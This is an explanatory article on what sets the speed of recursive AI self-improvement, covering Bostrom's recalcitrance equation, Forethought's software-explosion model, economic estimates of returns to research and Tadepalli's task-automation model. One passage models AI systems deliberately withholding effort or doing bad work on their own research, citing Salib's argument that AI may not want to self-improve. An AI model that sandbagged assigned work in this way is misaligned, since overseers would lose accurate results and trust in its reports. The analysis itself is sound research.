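# What Determines the Speed of Recursive Self-Improvement: Technical Difficulty, Resources and AI Participants

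## How the speed of an intelligence explosion is described

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The term covers both a system that modifies itself and a system that builds a separate successor. If the process is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating over a substantial period, researchers call this an intelligence explosion. They disagree widely about how fast one would be, and the scenarios they discuss for getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it range from minutes to centuries.

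The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones.

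Good's argument gives the direction of change but not its rate. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20 percent better than itself, the next improvement is 10 percent, the one after that is 5 percent, and the gains keep halving. Each machine builds a better one, as Good said, but their ability levels off about 46 percent above where it started. To conclude that an explosion will follow, one has to know how much each gain adds to design ability and how much harder the next gain is.

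### Bostrom's equation

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put those two quantities into a formula, in the book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort spent making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour from a gifted researcher counts for more than an hour from a poor one. It can come from the system itself, the project that builds it, or the rest of the world, including chip designers who don't know about the project. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The speed of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so a thousand researchers facing a recalcitrance of 100 make progress at the same rate as ten equally skilled researchers facing a recalcitrance of 1.

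Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a "takeoff" and classifies takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives the durations: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. These ranges don't cover a takeoff of a few weeks. In a slow takeoff, people would have time to build new institutions and learn by trial and error. In a moderate one they could improvise, and in a fast one they would have only the preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

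The system may reach what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work of others. Until then, progress speeds up when someone hires more staff or buys more computers, but after the crossover each gain in intelligence adds noticeably to the effort behind the next gain.

*Superintelligence 6* calculates how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too small to notice. If Google's products instead did most of what its employees do, a 10 percent improvement would make the staff close to 10 percent more productive, and the company would be at the crossover. So a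 tool has to do most of its makers' work to bring them near the crossover, however good it is at one task.

### Three shapes of growth

The equation becomes concrete for a system that supplies all of the effort and puts all of its intelligence into the task. Optimization power then equals intelligence, *I*, and with *R* for recalcitrance the equation reads

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{R}$$

Everything now depends on how *R* changes as *I* grows. Let *k* be a constant and *I*₀ the starting level.

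If recalcitrance is constant, *R* = *k*, the solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/*k*), which is exponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *kI*, the rate of improvement *I*/*R* is constant at 1/*k*. Intelligence grows linearly because research gets harder at the same pace as the system gets better at it, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

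If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, *R* = *k*/*I*, the rate is *I*²/*k* and the solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *I*₀*t*/*k*). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence grows without limit as *t* approaches *k*/*I*₀, where the denominator reaches zero. No physical machine can do this, and long before then it would run into some limit that pushed recalcitrance back up.

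The table starts all three systems at the same pace, with a first doubling in 12 months.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *I* | Linear | 24 months | 1,023 years |
| Constant | Exponential | 12 months | 10 years |
| Proportional to 1/*I* | Without limit in finite time | 6 months | Just under 2 years |

An observer who measured only the first year could not tell the two-year case from the thousand-year case, so the present pace of progress is weak evidence about an explosion. Better evidence would show whether recalcitrance is rising or falling, and how steeply.

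In one intermediate case, recalcitrance grows with the square root of *I*, and intelligence grows with the square of time. The gain per month keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Whether this counts as acceleration depends on whether one measures absolute or percentage gains, and some of the disagreement over the word "explosion" comes from this difference.

Bostrom's illustration of the steepest case assumes that outside effort stays constant while the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. This implies that recalcitrance is already falling as 1/*I*. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the outside effort, so total effort has doubled. Capacity then takes 7.5 months to double again and reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption of constant effort is doubtful. Spending on AI and the number of people working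 on it have risen steeply alongside the results, so past doublings do not show that recalcitrance fell.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made the case for the slow end. That paper lets both terms grow with intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{aI + b}{pI + q}$$

Here *aI* is the effort that the system supplies and *b* is the effort from outside, while *p* and *q* determine how recalcitrance rises. As *I* becomes large, *b* and *q* have less and less effect and the rate approaches *a*/*p*. Growth is then linear again, however much effort comes from outside. The reason to expect this is that a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search harder for each further one.

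Benthall also claims, unfairly, that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expected diminishing returns from cognitive drugs, from better organizations, and, once the easy gains had gone, from software copies of human brains. The two disagree about timing. *Superintelligence 6* breaks Bostrom's case for a takeoff of minutes to years into ten steps, one of which is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom had no measurement to support that step, and Benthall had none to show that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. A rise much gentler than that would still allow very fast growth.

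### What the equation leaves open

Nobody can settle the dispute by putting numbers into the equation, because nobody has measured optimization power or recalcitrance. As Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for either of them or for intelligence, and the choice of a measure for intelligence can by itself turn linear growth into exponential growth. Since recalcitrance means effort per unit of gain, the equation is true by definition. It provides information about the world only when someone measures effort and gain separately.

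*Superintelligence 6* makes a rough comparison of this kind for renewable energy, using public funding and indicators of technical progress. Funding rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the post finds surprisingly little relationship between that rise and progress. Some of the progress curves are almost straight lines. This is only one case, and money is a poor measure of quality-weighted effort, but the result is a reason not to assume that a surge of interest in AI would directly speed up progress.

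Even without numbers, the equation helps to sort the factors that could determine the speed into technical difficulty, resources, and the AI participants. The AI participants are the AI systems that do the research and engineering, considered as agents with their own goals.

Technical recalcitrance comes from the difficulty of finding and testing better ideas, and resource recalcitrance comes from scarce inputs such as chips, electricity, data and time. The distinction is useful because a better researcher finds a better algorithm sooner, but a power line or a chip factory takes a long time to build no matter who designs it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as constraints that might limit progress before intelligence does.

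Bostrom similarly distinguished algorithms from content and hardware. He found the recalcitrance of algorithms hard to judge, but content and hardware looked easy to improve, because a machine that could read with understanding might quickly absorb the whole internet, and a successful project could buy more hardware. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine able to read that fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. The commenter was right, as developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text, and on very large computers, while the models were still far below human researchers. Much of the easy improvement that Bostrom placed at the start of the takeoff therefore came before it.

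Benthall gives a different argument for the importance of resources. Nearly any intelligent task involves prediction, and a system that predicts by updating its beliefs on data can improve in four ways: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better prior assumptions, or getting better data. Its accuracy cannot exceed that of a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions before it has seen any evidence, and it has to get data from the outside world. On this account, a self-improving system would soon need faster hardware and better data more than better code. The argument establishes that limits exist but not how far above today's systems they are, and a takeoff could end well before reaching them.

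The AI participants belong in the numerator of the fraction because they supply effort. Bostrom gave little weight to the possibility that they would withhold it, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence and most systems should therefore want more of it. Benthall treats this motivation as necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that an AI's incentives so clearly favor self-improvement.

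An unwilling participant lowers optimization power and leaves recalcitrance unchanged. Ideas are still as hard to find and chips as scarce, but less effort goes into improving the system. Deliberately bad work has the same effect as a refusal, because optimization power is effort weighted by its quality.

If the system puts only a fraction *w* of its intelligence into the task, its effort is *wI*. With constant recalcitrance, growth is still exponential, but each doubling takes 1/*w* times as long, so a system that gives half its effort takes twice as long to double. If *w* falls to zero, only human effort remains. The system might also become more reluctant as it becomes more intelligent. If *w* shrinks in proportion to 1/*I*, total effort stays flat and growth is linear. Rising recalcitrance can also produce linear growth, so an observer could not tell from the growth curve alone which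 of the two was the cause.

### How much of the effort comes from AI

Reluctance can matter only to the extent that AI does the work. An Anthropic essay, which Fortune (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code and the documents. Then chatbots produced snippets for people to paste in, and from 2025 coding agents edited whole files. By mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. The essay gives no date for the final stage, "closing the loop", in which models build and train their successors. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

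Lines of code do not measure quality-weighted effort, so that does not establish that the company is past the crossover. One of Anthropic's own experiments shows why such effort is hard to measure. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling for performance on the task in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Measured by hours worked, the agents supplied nearly all of the effort, but they supplied a good deal less if choosing the right problem is most of what makes research valuable. There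 is no accepted way to weigh hours worked against the choice of problem.

A survey from November 2026 looks at a different kind of human involvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, ask where the feedback comes from that steers an AI system's improvement, and they distinguish four kinds:

- **Human-steered:** people judge the results, as when they compare pairs of answers and developers train a model on their preferences.
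- **Environment-grounded:** the task itself gives the verdict. A program passes its tests or fails them.
- **AI-facilitated:** another model does the judging, which helps where no test exists, such as with the quality of an essay.
- **Evolving:** the standards and the judges change too, as when a system rewrites its scoring rubric while the answers improve.

Human judgment plays a smaller role in each successive category, but the categories do not measure AI's share of the work. A model that writes all the code still counts as human-steered if people grade its output.

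Liu and colleagues also distinguish between an agent getting better at its tasks and an "improver" getting better at producing further gains. The improver is the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better, and there is little evidence that it does. In one comparison they report, a research agent discovered by an automated search competed with the original improver, with three runs each from the same starting point. Their scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

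Another system, MetaRSI-v1, did better. In its second round, an updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 without the update. After five rounds, the totals were 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without. These figures don't account for the resources used to update the improver. The gain per round also shrank both with and without updates, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance rose faster than the improver's contribution to the effort.

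## Whether research gets harder faster than AI adds researchers: Forethought's software model

MetaRSI-v1's shrinking gains are a small instance of a pattern that economists have known for decades: research effort can grow for a long time without progress getting any faster. After 1950 the number of researchers in rich countries rose several-fold, yet productivity grew no faster than before. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones explained this with an equation for how research produces better technology:

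$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labor and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating work or waiting for each other's results. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52 percent faster. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, percentage growth slows whenever *β* is above zero. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts that growth by 29 percent. If technical recalcitrance is measured as effort per percentage gain, *β* sets how steeply it rises.

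In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a report with Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, on what happens to this equation once AI does all of the research. They considered a software-only loop, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* = *C*·*A*, and the equation becomes

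$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *δC*^*λ**A*^(*λ*−*β*), which rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*. This condition for accelerating growth is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research. More chips would speed up the whole process but would not change whether *r* exceeds 1.

One can also try to measure the ratio *r*. When progress holds a steady percentage rate, *λ* times the growth rate of *L* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*, so *r* is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *L*, or how many times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Data from the years when people did all the research can therefore provide some evidence about a loop run by AI. The philosopher Toby Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both quantities exceed 1 when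 *λ* exceeds *β*, but their values differ. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

### Accelerating is different from fast

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the time until the next doubling by 2^(*β*−*λ*). Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and *λ* is 0.6.

| *β* | *r* | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 100 months |
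| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.2 | 3 | 15 days | 23 months |

With *β* at 0.5, efficiency in the model goes to infinity after about 90 months, but the first ten doublings take only 15 months less than they would at a constant rate. The early difference between acceleration and deceleration could also easily be too small for existing measures of software progress to detect. The second doubling takes 5.6 months in the accelerating case and 6.7 months in the decelerating one.

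The starting pace can matter more than the acceleration. If the first doubling took five years, the process with *β* at 0.5 would need 37 years for ten doublings, even though it kept speeding up. A process with *β* at 0.75 whose first doubling took half a month would slow down but still complete ten doublings in about eight months.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same distinction differently. He defines a "recursive reproduction number" as the feedback from better AI to later research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain fades. The baseline speed of research multiplies both quantities, so it cancels out. A company can therefore speed up its research by adding money and staff and still remain below 1. A system just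 above 1 may look for a while like an ordinary speed-up.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer vision. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training efficiency in that field doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from this estimate and adjusts it for ways a software-only loop would differ.

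| Step | *r* after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add gains after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

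The researchers in Davidson and Houlden's model are copies of an AI, so a doubling of software in the table's second row means an improvement that helps as much as having twice as many copies. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable system for the same money, and a more capable researcher may be worth several copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency was worth 1.7 doublings of copies, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and chose a value of 2.

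The result depends heavily on that choice. Using 1.7 instead of 2, with every later adjustment kept in proportion, gives a final estimate of 1.02, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. The median of 1.2 is therefore poor evidence that the loop would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance of initial acceleration is just the share of that distribution above 1.

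The adjustment for hardware scale comes from comparing two measurements. Epoch found that efficiency at image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months, but it held performance fixed and so left out methods that only help on bigger machines. Language models show a similar gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms improved pretraining efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at a small one.

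In an extreme version of this, capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays fixed, capability cannot exceed *T*² however good the algorithms become, so no value of *r* can keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, in which developers had reason to look for methods that suited large machines because they expected to have more computing power every year. With fixed hardware, they would look for other methods.

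Ho and Whitfill, two researchers connected with Epoch, have doubts about the whole exercise. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were all above 1, and highest for language models, but with very wide uncertainty. Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. Residual connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers, are standard in language models, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that heavily inspired them.

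So Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the inputs of one company, OpenAI. They took its spending on compute as growing at 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, both in natural-log units, and weighted compute at two thirds, so research input grew at about 1.15. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1, which gives an *r* of 0.96. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from academics, whose numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have increased it.

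These spillovers affect the outcome as well as the measurement. In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can be self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is. Suppose two similar laboratories each return 0.7 of a gain to themselves in the next cycle and pass 0.4 to the other. Each alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they return 1.1 of the gain.

The biggest numerical disagreement is over how much to lower *r* to account for scarce computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce theirs by only a quarter. Using the larger cut instead would lower Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to about 0.5.

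Even with perfect data, Jones's equation may be the wrong one. Economists built it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and here it is applied to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill also point out that the model counts copies, whereas people who worry about an intelligence explosion usually have smarter AI in mind. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would do very little for AI research.

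### What Forethought forecast

Davidson and Houlden put their range for *r* into a simulation that begins when AI takes over all the research at one developer. They define this as the point when the developer has 30 AI systems for each human researcher, and each system is as capable as a human researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. Research labor is then 900 times what it was.

Progress would speed up by far less than that. In Davidson and Houlden's model, labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally, so a 30-fold gain in thinking speed makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes it only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together, the two gains make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is lower, at 8 times,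 with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of software progress, so progress eventually slows even if *r* starts above 1. They estimated this limit by comparing machine learning with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning. They widened this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

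Davidson and Houlden then guessed how far a learner could improve on the brain. A person sees very little data for the size of the brain, and most of it has nothing to do with AI research. Brain cells can only learn from their neighbors, and people have to coordinate through language. Multiplied together, the low guesses for all such factors give about 4 powers of ten and the high guesses give 14, which they cut to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. The total is 6 to 16 powers of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

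The simulation produces the following odds from these inputs. Progress is measured in years at the recent pace, counting both hardware and software.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Most of the median outcome comes from the initial eightfold speed-up in software progress, and very little comes from later acceleration. With *r* at 1.2 and the other parameters at their medians, each doubling takes at most 3.4 percent less time than the one before. Even if *r* never fell, progress would become twice as fast only after 20 doublings, a million-fold improvement. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so eight times the old software pace, held for a year with no further feedback, already amounts to four years of overall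 progress. The eightfold speed-up is therefore the first assumption to examine for anyone who doubts the 60 percent.

The returns to research matter much more for the 20 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year. That much progress requires limits more than ten powers of ten away and an *r* that stays favorable until software is close to them. The distance to the limits is also the model's weakest input. In the comments under the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an author accepted that the range for this distance should be much wider, which would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions. A wider range would presumably also extend downward.

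All of these odds assume full automation and no pauses for safety checks or legal review. That is one reason they are higher than the forecasts Cunningham and colleagues cite from a 2025 pilot study. In that study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

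### Evolution, microchips and the limits of algorithms

People debated the returns to research on intelligence long before they had data on AI software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued for high returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to Davidson and Houlden's summary, he expected an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds" and drew on chess algorithms, economic growth and human evolution.

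The most distinctive argument that *β* is low around the human level comes from evolution. Human brains are more than three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that growth took a few million years. Larger brains did not make natural selection any better at improving brains, yet the later improvements were worth at least as much as the earlier ones, taking our ancestors from stone tools to science. In Jones's terms, effort stayed about the same and returns did not collapse, which we would expect if *β* were low.

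Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave what is probably the best reply in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for skill with technology. When that skill became an advantage in our lineage, large, easy gains were still available. AI developers have been selecting for useful abilities all along, so they have less reason to expect similar gains. Some of the gap between people and chimpanzees also comes from knowledge that people accumulated over generations while their brains hardly changed.

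The philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from human research in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that ideas get harder to find in many fields, and that even a modest rise in difficulty would compound over the many rounds of improvement an intelligence explosion would need. Computer chips are a standard example. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

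Those numbers are weaker evidence for Thorstad's view than they seem. At one doubling every two years, transistor density doubled about 21 times in that period, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, so *r* is about 5. Chip research became far harder, but it would still have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors. Rising difficulty only means that *β* is above zero, and a self-improving system can still accelerate as long as *β* stays below *λ*.

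Chips are an unusually favorable case, though. The same work implies an *r* of roughly 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, and chipmakers also needed increasingly expensive factories, which researchers cannot replace. Thorstad's argument is strongest as a claim about typical fields, since most are closer to the economy as a whole than to chips. Davidson and Houlden themselves suspect that software will move toward the average as it matures.

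Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Nobody knows whether research output is more like the ratings or the odds. Forethought's model avoids the question by converting every gain into copies, using the same factor of 1.7, 2 or 2.5 that determined whether *r* was clearly above 1.

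Benthall's argument about the limits of prediction implies that better algorithms alone should gain little, so it applies especially to self-improvement through software. Benthall did not consider the argument decisive, and listed the difficulty of getting better data as unknown.

Evidence since 2017 counts against the claim that better algorithms gain little. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Researchers also improved the starting assumptions that Benthall had treated as fixed. A neural network's architecture is in effect an assumption about what patterns to expect, and people choose architectures by training models and comparing them. An AI that designs its successor can choose an architecture the same way, even though it may be unable to change its own assumptions.

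Benthall's point about data has held up better. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, through better filtering of web text and better material for the later stages of training. If so, part of the 700-fold gain came from data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, while AI systems could help produce new training tasks indefinitely. How the gain divides between data and algorithms is an open question, and one of the first that Ho and Whitfill want to test with controlled experiments.

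### How strong the loop was in 2026

Forethought's simulation starts from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine researchers, most of them economists, worked out a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. Progress in software sustains its own acceleration if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The two new terms are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. *ε*_*R,C* measures how much research effort rises with AI capability, and *ε*_*C,A* measures how much capability rises with software efficiency. Under full automation in the simple model, software that is 1 percent more efficient supplies 1 percent more researchers. The two elasticities then multiply to 1, which leaves Forethought's condition that *r* exceed 1.

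Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and find that doubling the computation behind a model raises its score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double the research effort behind the next round, or add 15 percent more effort per point.

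They estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by about half, but the threshold requires it to double.

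The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also applies only to engineering, which is one part of research. Both points suggest that the loop was weaker than the calculation implies. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would have been 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

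The value of *r* is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting methods applied after pretraining. If research inputs still tripled each year, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual figure. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than it used to and software progress is not, *r* is below 1.

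Because these inputs are so uncertain, the finding that the loop was below the threshold is tentative. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two members of the group call the calibration a first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered several reasons an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data and computing power, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

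One of those reasons is that AI may be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total by a quarter, and doubling it again cuts only another eighth of the original total. Even if the process needed no computation, the total would only halve. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

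## Cheaper AI and more capable AI: Tadepalli's model and two tests of AI researchers

Research as a whole could stall in the same way if AI learned to do most research tasks but not all. Forethought's simulation can't show this, because it starts with AI doing every task. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the earlier period, when AI does some tasks and people do the rest.

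Jones's equation measures all research labor on a single scale, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a stronger one. Ho and Whitfill had a similar worry about unlimited copies of GPT-2, but they kept the equation. Tadepalli changes how it counts researchers.

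### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli divides research into tasks and models AI progress as gains in efficiency and capability. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do, so it rises if a new model debugs training code with half the computing power the old one needed. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, so it rises if the new model can also judge which results are worth pursuing when the old one could not.

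In the model, doing a familiar task better also counts as efficiency, so one excellent piece of code is worth some number of adequate ones. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole but keeps it within each task, where it is easier to believe. As a result, an AI with far better research judgment than any human would count only as more efficient, and the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment.

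Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *X* the work that AI can supply, measured in human researchers. The stock of chips is fixed, so *X* grows only when efficiency does. With *α* for capability, total research output is

$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, so the tasks depend on each other. For example, a thousand well-run experiments achieve little if nobody has chosen a good question. The formula holds as long as AI labor is at least as plentiful per task as human labor. Otherwise people help with the automated tasks too, and output is *L* + *X*.

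Output cannot exceed *L* + *X*, the total amount of labor. It also cannot exceed *L*/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1−*σ*)), however much AI labor is available, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, AI that can do 80 percent of research tasks, and enough chips to supply the work of 400 more researchers. With *σ* at 0.5, the formula becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{0.8^2/X + 0.2^2/100}$$

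and output starts at 500. Now let efficiency rise a thousandfold while capability stays at 80 percent. The last two columns of the table show how fast AI technology grows in percentage terms, relative to the start. They use *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, which gave accelerating growth under full automation.

| Efficiency | AI labor (*X*) | Research output (*R*) | Growth rate, AI does 80% of tasks | Growth rate, AI does all tasks |
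|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,786 | 68% | 126% |
| 100 | 40,000 | 2,404 | 26% | 158% |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 2,490 | 8% | 200% |

AI labor grows a thousandfold but research output grows only fivefold, because the 100 people doing the remaining fifth of the tasks keep output below 2,500. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the parts of an activity where productivity doesn't rise come to determine the pace of the whole. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so growth falls to a twelfth of its starting rate.

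The stall can end abruptly. If capability rises to 90 percent when AI labor already equals that of 400,000 researchers, output jumps from about 2,500 to about 9,800.

Capability gains without efficiency gains fail for a different reason: the same chips cover more tasks, with less AI labor for each. If AI labor stays at 400, raising capability from 80 percent to 90 or even 99 percent leaves output at 500.

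To get a general condition, Tadepalli lets efficiency grow in proportion to *A*^*η* and the share of tasks that only people can do shrink in proportion to *A*^(−*μ*). In the long run, research output follows the slower of the two limits, one growing as *A*^*η* and the other as *A*^(*μ*/(1−*σ*)). Progress keeps accelerating only if both grow fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of ideas:

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

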